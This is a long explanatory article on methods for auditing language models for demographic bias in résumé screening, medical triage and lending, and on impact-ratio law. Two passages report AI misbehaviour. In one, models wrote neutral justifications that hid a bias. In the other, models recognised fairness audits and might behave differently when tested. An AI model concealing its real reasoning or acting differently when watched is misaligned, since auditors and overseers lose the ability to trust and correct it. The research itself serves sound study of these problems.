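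The study's equivalence tests on 50 cases written by a clinician showed that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because nine of the 238 differences in how often models offered one could have been larger than ten percentage points. Several models also offered an opioid to almost every White man, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

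The study also used six cases of its own, too few for any difference to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews averaged the difference within each case and tested whether the averages tended to have the same sign. If identity had no effect, each average would be as likely to be positive as negative. Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so even if all six averages had the same sign, the p-value would be 2/64, or 0.031. With seven patients to compare, Holm's procedure requires at least one p-value below 0.05/7, or 0.007. More answers to the same six cases could not have lowered the p-value below 0.031.

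Responses differed much more between models than between patients within a model. In the clinician's cases, the White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one model and 93% of those from another. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient far more than the patient's race did in any one model.

### Why published results point in different directions

Several prominent results in 2024 pointed towards bias against minority applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure their similarity. They put different names on more than 500 real résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. The selections favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names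 in 8.6%. In comparisons between men, they favoured White names every time. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), by Haozhe An and colleagues, studied emails about hiring decisions. According to Young and Matthews, the emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the prompt.

Other early results showed smaller biases. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT score résumés from 0 to 100. Karvonen and Marks describe the racial and gender biases that study found as only 1–2% (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025), and Rozado cites the study as an earlier case of higher scores for women.

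Since then, many tests have found no gap or one in the opposite direction. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small racial and gender biases in three current models, even after attempts to provoke bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tried 80 Indian names on each résumé and found no overall difference in scores, though differences may remain for particular combinations of model and job. Changes in the models may explain the shift. The 14-model experiment is consistent with this explanation, as is research on pain management, where an earlier study found significant differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

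But model generation can't fully explain why studies get conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of résumé screening by the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

Results depend on the outcome researchers measure. The 22 models Rozado tested favoured women noticeably when choosing between CVs and hardly at all when rating them separately. The way researchers report an outcome can also affect how large a difference appears. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found differences of more than two standard deviations between some groups' résumés and versions with no name, but some of the models gave almost the same score every time. If a model's scores for each version have a standard deviation of half a point, a difference of one point out of 100 is two standard deviations.

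The choice of names can reverse the result. In Wilson and Caliskan's main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. When they used equally common names with the same models and résumés, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The 85.1% figure may therefore partly measure how familiar a name is.

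Studies also compare different groups, so a preference for White over Hispanic applicants in one study doesn't contradict a preference for Black over White applicants in another.

The rest of the prompt is another possible cause, but the evidence conflicts. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when they used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* also added language about fitting in with a company's culture, but race and gender made little difference. The two studies used different models and résumés, so it is unclear from their results alone which difference was responsible.

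Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that earlier studies differ in their models, materials and measures all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice. In their own study of 40,726 requests, no planned demographic comparison remained statistically significant after correction. The firmest explanations come from studies that changed one thing and kept the rest the same, as Rozado did with the type of question and Wilson and Caliskan did with the names.

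### What these experiments can't show about a product

An employer buys a product in which a vendor has added instructions, hiring criteria and perhaps a cutoff score to the model, and a recruiter may review the results. Any of these could shrink or widen a gap found in the bare model's one-word answers. A finding that GPT-4o-mini favours Black names by 0.61 points therefore doesn't prove that a product built on it does, and a finding of no gap in the model doesn't prove that the product has none.

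The cutoff alone could make a large difference to the measured gap. In the 14-model experiment, approval rates ranged from 13% to 91%, so each model's gap describes how it treats candidates near its own cutoff. An employer who can interview only one applicant in 50 would want to know how the model treats candidates near a much stricter cutoff. The model might treat the strongest candidates equally and only the weaker ones differently, or the reverse.

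A product that removes names before the model reads a résumé would pass any name-swap test, but the model could still respond to other signs of race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black institution such as Morehouse College or from a mostly White one such as Emory University. This produced bias in some models. The reasoning the models wrote before deciding didn't reveal the bias, because they gave neutral justifications for their decisions.

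Even a perfect test of the product would describe only the applicants and the version tested. Most of these experiments used invented candidates, while real résumés differ in style, detail and quality in ways that may be related to race or sex. Nghiem and colleagues think this makes their figures a conservative estimate of bias in practice, but they didn't test that. Young and Matthews warn that companies that host models can also change them without notice.

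Someone with access to the product can avoid several of these problems by running the same experiment on the whole system, with the vendor's instructions, the employer's cutoff and résumés like those it receives. *Can AI Judge You?* similarly recommends validating the model and the decision rule together, separately for each type of job.

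## What a name swap changes besides the name

A name-swap experiment works only if nothing but the name changes. This is hard to guarantee with language models, because they often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without altering its meaning. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical case changes both the patient's sex and the wording, and either change could cause a different answer.

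*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. An experimenter can't change a patient's sex directly, only the words that express it, and there are several ways to word it. If the model responds differently to wordings that mean the same thing, the experimenter can't attribute the whole change in its answers to sex.

To account for what a name swap changes besides the name, researchers measure a paraphrase baseline, the amount by which outputs change when they reword a prompt but keep its meaning. It works rather like the placebo group in a drug trial.

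### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

The test needs three versions of each prompt: the original, one with the attribute swapped, and a paraphrase. To make the paraphrase, Yang and colleagues count the tokens (words or word fragments) that the swap changed, then have a language model reword the original by about the same amount. In one case, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her sex changes one of the message's 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

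The edits being compared have to be the same size because bigger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one question in 6% of the cases, and when they reworded 60% of the tokens, it did so in 14%.

They then give all three versions to the model and measure how far each edit moved the output. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the answer changes. It misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, because the likelier answer is still "yes". The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the two distributions directly. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common, and for 95% and 85% it is about 0.02. For each prompt, they calculate

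Δ = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

If the average of Δ is significantly above zero, the swap moved the outputs more than a similar amount of rewording did.

Yang and colleagues first tried this on 919 medical exam questions from MedQA where the patient's sex was not relevant. Swapping the sex changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. Chance could easily produce that difference of about 7 answers (p = 0.27). Someone who saw only the 14.9% might well have reported serious gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but the difference was significant (p = 0.04), so sex did seem to matter slightly more than wording in that model.

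They also re-examined the 100 medical cases in MedPerturb, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They had two Llama models answer three yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. With two models, three questions, four kinds of edit and five measures of change, there were 120 tests. Only five were significant after Bonferroni correction, and all five came from an edit that made the patient's language more colourful. The gender edits never changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did.

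Running the same prompt again, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their résumé summaries, is a weaker control than paraphrasing it because it captures only the model's random variation. Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of identical reruns. On MedPerturb, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues caution that the two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

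A test this demanding might never detect anything, so the researchers tried it on a question where sex obviously matters. When they asked the smaller Llama model whether the patient was male, swapping the sex changed 87% of the answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. This shows that the test can detect a huge effect, but not that 100 cases are enough to detect a small one.

The paraphrases are another weakness. A "fairly intense" ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a model that responds differently to the two is reacting to more than wording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect paraphrases inflate the baseline, which makes the test conservative because a real effect of sex must be larger to stand out. They therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from a paraphrase, not as proof that sex has no effect.

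### Size and direction

Flip rates and JSD ignore the direction of a change, so a model can score exactly the same on name swaps as on paraphrases and still disadvantage a group. Suppose a screener reviews 1,000 files three times: once as written with group A names, once after a paraphrase, and once with group B names.

| Edit | Approvals that become rejections | Rejections that become approvals | Flip rate | Change in approval rate |
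|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50 | 50 | 10% | 0 points |
| Group B name | 80 | 20 | 10% | −6 points |

The flip rates are equal, so a test that compares them would not detect an effect specific to the names. But McNemar's test on the 80 and the 20 gives a statistic of about 35, which is highly significant.

Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 scenarios in which a model gives a yes-or-no recommendation about a person. They compared a white, 60-year-old man with 14 variations in gender, race or age. In Llama-3.1-70B, making the man Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, a rise that would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 variations differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline in either model.

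None of the tests behind that result took direction into account. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds in some scenarios and lowered them in others, they could have moved the outputs just as far without favouring anyone. The result therefore doesn't show that an average shift of 1.00 towards Black applicants is only sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues recorded the log-odds for all three versions of every scenario, so testing for direction would need no new data.

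In a signed test on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, Qwen3-32B had to say whether each of 4,472 biographies belonged to a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, an effect far too consistent to be chance. But the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the swap than with a paraphrase. The model was confident about most biographies, and a fall of 0.5 lowers a 99% chance only to 98.4%, though it lowers a 50% chance to about 38%. The same shift could matter much more to applicants close to a cutoff.

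A significant shift in one direction doesn't prove that the attribute caused it, because rewording can also shift answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated a study of GPT-2, an early language model, on 50 cases about pain treatment. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant after correction. For four of those five, paraphrasing the cases also significantly changed the average probability that the model would refuse treatment. This weakens the case for racial bias in GPT-2 but doesn't refute it, because two significant effects can still differ in size.

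### What else a name conveys

Swapping names could shift a model's outputs consistently for reasons unrelated to race. If the names chosen for group B are rarer, a model that favours familiar names will disadvantage group B in every comparison, and paraphrasing another part of the prompt won't reproduce that effect.

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The preferences depended heavily on the sentence. The results fit what Wilson and Caliskan found when they changed how common their names were, although the models here were not making hiring decisions.

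Names also suggest social class. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models guessed the race behind each name, and their guesses always matched the intended group. One model also judged 93% of the Black names to be lower status, while another, Qwen, judged none of them to be. An audit that used these names could therefore measure the combined effect of race and class in one model and something closer to the effect of race alone in another. *AgentFairBench* also discusses whether the names signal national origin, and it does not interpret any result for its Hispanic names as an effect of race.

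The best control for a name is probably another name. The study of Chilean surnames included ten rare surnames with no particular status, because elite surnames also tend to be uncommon. All eight models linked the elite surnames with high status more strongly than the rare ones, so rarity alone can't explain the association. The study also included applications with no surname. Compared with these, Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores to applications with surnames, by 2.74 points for elite names, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. A tester who compared only elite surnames with blank applications would have reported bias against the elite. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* interprets the pattern as a response to the presence of a name.

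*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, separates the parts of a swap further. Its main test changes the patient's name and gender together. Another changes only the gender, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name typical of Black women. If changing Keisha to Aaliyah alters as many decisions as changing her to a White woman, most of the changes in the second case probably have little to do with race. Whether the changes favor one group still needs a separate check with several names per group, because one odd name could shift a group's average by itself.

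Names are only one way to signal a group. A prompt can also state someone's race outright, and models trained to be careful about race may respond more cautiously to that than to a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. Young and Matthews report that this study covered 14.8 million prompts and that the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. To draw conclusions about race, a tester therefore needs to find the same pattern with other cues.

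### Résumés without names

Résumés without names can still reveal an applicant's background, as the alumni networks did in Karvonen and Marks's test. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) started with 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added subtle signs of gender and ethnicity to make 4,000 more. According to Chen and Xiao's *Beyond the Name* (2026), that study attributed the models' ability to infer ethnicity mainly to the languages applicants listed, which an employer could delete.

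Chen and Xiao tested whether deleting names from résumés would be enough to hide an applicant's background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, with English as the only language listed. The versions differed in a short section on community activities and interests, which could suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. On average, nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

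This hardly affected the scores. Any common difference between the minority versions and the Anglo ones was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so there were no differences in their yes-or-no decisions to measure. The Chilean study found no reliable relationship between how strongly a model linked surnames with status and how much surnames affected its decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models the true figure could be quite different. A model that can infer an applicant's background could discriminate, but a tester has to measure its decisions to find out whether it does.

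### Ratings and rankings

The format of the question may also affect the result. Lukk (2026) reported that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each task, they put 40 names on the same 12 profiles. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

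The 36 planned comparisons that came out null covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three tasks and three formats. The reversal did not appear either.

The ratings came closest to showing a bias. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the 0.090 that Lukk found. In lending, they scored 0.045 points higher, about three standard errors from zero. That difference would have been significant if it had been the study's only comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the ratings fit a small, consistent advantage for Black names.

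They also ran equivalence tests, using the gaps Lukk had published as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The first hiring rankings were too imprecise for these tests, so they collected 12,000 more ranked applications. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. The table compares Black and White names. Its figures for lending and triage are derived from the study's estimates and standard errors.

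| Task | Format | Largest gap that the data leave open | Gap of the published size excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Rating | 0.084 points | Yes |
| Lending | Rating | About 0.07 points | Yes |
| Triage | Rating | About 0.02 points | Yes |
| Hiring | Ranking | 0.052 positions | Yes |
| Lending | Ranking | At least 0.077 positions | No |
| Triage | Ranking | At least 0.137 positions | No |

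In Lukk's study, the ranking penalty of 0.067 positions applied to Asian applicants. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models approved Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than White names, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. On average across the five models, that rules out anything close to the invented screener's two-point gap for Black names, but it leaves the question open for Asian names.

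Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to test whether their method would find them. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero. The method works for large gaps, but this test gives little reason to trust it on gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

The study doesn't rule out effects smaller than these limits, or bias in response to dialect, photographs or explicit statements of race. Its prompts were short, and four of the five models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a small follow-up with reasoning turned on, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points in the two models tested.

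### Effects of the audit itself

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that the design of an audit affects its verdict more than demographic bias does. The evidence for this comparison is weak, since the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. Still, an audit that always listed the White candidate first would clearly confuse the effect of position with the effect of race.

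A different design error nearly produced a false finding of racism. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of the hiring test with new instructions to see whether the wording mattered. With one version, Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White names. But this smaller test paired each application with only some of the names, and the Black names were on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, and the ones with White names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the effect of the new wording on only the applications that both groups shared, the difference shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They then repeated the test with every application spread equally across the groups, and the difference was +0.01.

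A model may also recognise an audit and behave differently than in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was probably for. When the four candidates in the request differed only in names that signalled different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time. When asked to explain in their own words, they described it as such a test 89% of the time.

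The multiple-choice question exaggerates how often models recognise audits. The models chose the fairness option 70% of the time for comparisons that hid the racial contrast among candidates of varying quality, but they also chose it 74% of the time for similar comparisons with no racial contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described the hidden audits as bias tests only 2% of the time, and never did so for applications they had assessed one at a time.

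In the obvious audits, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they were just as likely to describe those comparisons as bias tests. The instructions allowed equal ranks and the applications were equally good, so the ties don't show that the models were fair or that they had spotted the test and hidden their preferences. The ranking results therefore have to come from the hidden audits.

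### Forced choices

Forcing a model to choose between two résumés, without allowing ties, can create a difference that looks like discrimination. Chen and Xiao paired each résumé that suggested a background with a version that left out the section on activities and interests. When the models had to pick one, they usually picked whichever came first. The ratio between the selection rates of minority and Anglo versions was as low as 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

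The models had also picked résumés with a group-neutral section more often than those suggesting any of the five backgrounds, including Anglo. Chen and Xiao attribute this to a preference for more complete résumés. That preference may explain why a résumé with the section would beat one without it, but it less clearly explains why a neutral section would beat an equally complete section about, say, a Vietnamese community group.

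Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* that forced choices can reveal real preferences. They presented every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out. In one test, ten models had to decide which of two people should get some advantage, with no information that favoured either. Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman over the man in nearly nine out of ten cases, but treated men and women almost identically when it considered one person at a time. The difference between the two formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to determine the right answer.

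When offered a neutral option, the models often chose it, but when they picked a person, their choices still favoured one group.

Both findings can be true. A model that must choose between two equally good candidates has to break the tie somehow, and it may consistently use position, gender or both. An employer who asks a model to pick one of two finalists should want to know how it breaks ties. But a result from a forced-choice test is much weaker evidence about a screener that scores each application separately.

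### When another model looks for bias

Researchers who study free text often have a second language model judge whether each passage is biased. This adds another source of error, because spelling mistakes can change the judge's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype. For example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge had to classify each answer as pointing to one of the two named people or to neither.

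Ryu and colleagues then added typos to about 30% of the words and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the people 240 times, and did the reverse only twice. It had judged a little over half of the original answers neutral, so there was ample room for changes in both directions. The imbalance was much smaller in more reliable judges, and GPT-5.4's counts were 30 and 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole passage to conclude that it favours neither person, but may pick one after understanding only a single fragment.

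The researchers call the new verdicts "fabricated" bias, but they did not check whether the original verdicts were right or whether the judge picked the person the stereotype would suggest. The experiment shows that typos make some judges less likely to answer "neither". The problem is probably small for text written by a language model, which contains few typos. It could be serious when a judge compares messages written by different groups of people, because a group that makes more spelling mistakes could appear to write more biased text.

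## Records of deployed systems and their use in law

An audit that uses invented candidates may not show how real applicants would fare, and the model might behave differently when it detects a test. Records of real decisions avoid both problems. An employer that has used a screener for a year can count how many people from each group applied and how many of them the screener approved. A difference in approval rates between groups is harder to explain, because nobody assigned the applicants to groups at random.

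### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual summary of such records is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. This is the same 80% rule that VeriFair checked. Passing or failing it doesn't establish whether an employer broke the law.

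The ratio ignores sample size, so it can disagree with a significance test in either direction:

| Group B approved | Group A approved | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 of 10,000 | 5,600 of 10,000 | 0.96 | Passes | 0.005 |
| 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | 0.66 |
| 400 of 10,000 | 600 of 10,000 | 0.67 | Fails | Under one in a billion |

The first row shows the invented screener's approval rates, 54% and 56%. Those rates pass the rule at any sample size, even one large enough to give strong evidence that the gap is real.

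The second row fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily produce a gap that large. Its p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often ten approvals scattered at random among 20 applicants would split at least as unevenly as six to four. This happens about two times in three. A screener that gave every applicant the same 50% chance of approval would fail the four-fifths rule in about 56% of samples this small.

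The third row has the same two-point gap as the first, but at an employer that approves only one applicant in 20. Two points are a much larger share of 6% than of 56%, so the ratio falls to 0.67.

Under the federal guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

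### What can produce a gap in the records

Approval rates can differ between groups because the applicants' qualifications differ. Suppose a screener approves 80% of applicants who hold a professional licence and 20% of those who don't, whatever their group. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have the licence, the screener will approve 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though applicants with the same qualifications have the same chance of approval in both groups.

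Differences in qualifications can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose instead that 40% of group A and 60% of group B have the licence. The screener still approves 80% of licensed and 20% of unlicensed applicants in group A, but only 70% and 5% in group B. Both groups have an approval rate of 44%, so the impact ratio is 1.

An auditor who knows about the licences can compare similarly qualified people, but has to decide which qualifications to hold constant. If the job doesn't need a licence, asking for one may be the practice that puts group B at a disadvantage, and adjusting for licences would remove that disadvantage from the figures. US employers can defend a requirement that has a disparate racial impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

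Records often don't show which group each applicant belongs to. Applicants can leave a question about race blank, and the blanks may not be random. Suppose a screener approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from each group, but 200 of the rejected applicants from group B never gave their race. The records will show 500 approvals out of 800 for group B, or 62.5%, against 50% for group A. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, and group A appears to be at a disadvantage. An auditor can guess race from names or age from graduation years, but wrong guesses add more errors.

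A small employer may have too few decisions to measure a gap between groups, so a vendor might pool the records of all its customers. But pooling can hide a gap at one of them. Suppose ten employers each receive 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Nine approve half of each group's applications, while the tenth approves half of group A's and 30% of group B's. Together they approve 50% of group A's applications and 48% of group B's, a ratio of 0.96, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.6.

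Pooling records across employers can also create a gap that no single employer has. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 applicants, and the first approves 60% of each group while the second approves 20% of each. If the first employer's applicants are 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the second's are 200 from group A and 800 from group B, the pooled approval rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. The ratio of 0.54 arises only because most of group B applied to the employer that approves fewer people.

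### Two methods on the same applicants

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried both kinds of evidence on one set of real applications. They used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants. The researchers built their own screener, in which GPT-3.5 read each résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

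They first calculated impact ratios. The records contained no self-reported race or gender, so they coded both by watching the interviews. If only a score of 5 counted as a pass, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants did better and the gender gap nearly vanished. At a pass mark of 3, all the groups did about equally well.

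The estimates at the higher pass marks were too imprecise to support a strong conclusion. The pool had about 360 Black and 310 White applicants. If a quarter of each group had received the top score, the 95% interval around an impact ratio of 1 would have run from about 0.77 to 1.30. The same data would have been compatible with equal rates and with failing the four-fifths rule. Even a precise ratio could not have shown whether the model favoured some groups or applicants in those groups were better qualified.

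Gaebler and colleagues then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, picked at random. This gave them about 6,400 applications per model, with the same qualifications in every group. All eight models rated women moderately higher than men. Most also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller in the two models from Mistral.

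Gaebler and colleagues checked on GPT-3.5 whether the result depended on their set-up. They reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time. The models they tested are now old, and they warn against generalising to other jobs or applicants.

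The experiment was more precise but tested a narrower question. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. Race and gender could still be predicted from the redacted text, so much of that information remained. A name swap misses any bias that works through these remaining traces. The impact ratio includes that bias but doesn't separate it from everything else that differs between the groups.

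### Real conversations with a chatbot

An auditor can count the decisions in hiring records, but most chatbot conversations don't end in a yes-or-no decision. People also ask chatbots for such different things that differences between the answers given to men and women would mostly reflect differences in what they asked.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) tested whether a user's name, which ChatGPT may know from earlier conversations, affects how well the chatbot serves that person. The researchers took real user requests, generated answers under names typical of different groups, and had another language model compare the answers for harmful stereotypes, so no employee had to read private conversations. The study covered six of OpenAI's models, 66 kinds of task, two genders and four races.

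Answers were about equally good whatever the name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in roughly one in 1,000 answers on average and one in 100 in the worst cases, which were mostly open-ended tasks such as writing a story. In one example, a request for simple projects for "ECE" produced ideas for early childhood education under a woman's name and for electrical and computer engineering under a man's. Either reading is reasonable, and a user who saw only one would have had no reason to complain.

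Real requests make the result more relevant to ordinary use than invented prompts would. Swapping the names removes the differences between what men and women ask, but it also excludes any unfairness that comes from those differences, such as worse answers to people who write in a dialect. The judge was another possible source of error, as it was in the experiment with typos. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge about gender, but less often about race.

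### New York City's audit law

Employers rarely publish their selection rates, but New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires some of them to. Before using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion, an employer must have an independent auditor examine it and must post a summary of the results. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. It must also include the source of the data and the number of people the auditor left out because their group was unknown.

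For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% will learn little from this about each group's results at that cutoff. The rules also don't require a confidence interval or a significance test, so a ratio based on 20 people can look as reliable as one based on 20,000.

Under some conditions, an employer can rely on an audit that pools records from several of the vendor's customers. If there are too few real decisions for a meaningful calculation, the auditor can use test data instead. A published ratio may therefore be based on few or none of the employer's own applicants.

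The law doesn't forbid a low ratio. As Gaebler and colleagues note, it doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, and it lets them decide whether the law covers them at all. The city's rules apply only to tools that largely replace human judgement, for instance because the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor. An employer can therefore avoid publishing anything by concluding that its recruiters make the decisions.

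Most employers seem to have published no audit. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. An outsider can't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many weren't covered by it. The 18 audits may also be unrepresentative, because an employer with an embarrassing ratio has more reason to decide that it is exempt.

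Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Statistics in the Supreme Court

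Long before employers used language models, the US Supreme Court had to decide what a gap between groups can prove.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Rodrigo Partida, convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries, which decide whether to charge someone with a crime. Mexican Americans made up 79% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the actual number was 29 standard deviations too low. The Supreme Court held that these figures were enough to require an explanation from the state, and that the state had failed to provide one. In a footnote, the Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was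 random.

Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court held that gross statistical disparities alone can establish an initial case of a pattern of discrimination, which the employer must then answer. The school district, in the suburbs of St Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Whether that number was suspicious depended on which area's teachers it was compared with. If the area included the city of St Louis, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was 62, and the district was more than six standard deviations below it. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the expected number was 23, which put the district less than two standard deviations below. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which comparison was right.

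In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statistical pattern of racial disparity did not prove discrimination in an individual death sentence. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed that the study was sound but rejected his claim by five votes to four, because he had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and the study couldn't show that.

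The statistics in *McCleskey* had to support a different kind of claim from those in *Hazelwood*, though they were not obviously weaker. Partida challenged how a county chose its grand juries, and in *Hazelwood* the government challenged how a school district hired. A pattern across many choices is direct evidence for such claims. McCleskey, however, needed a conclusion about his own death sentence. The Court also noted that a different jury had decided each death penalty case, weighing many factors particular to the defendant.

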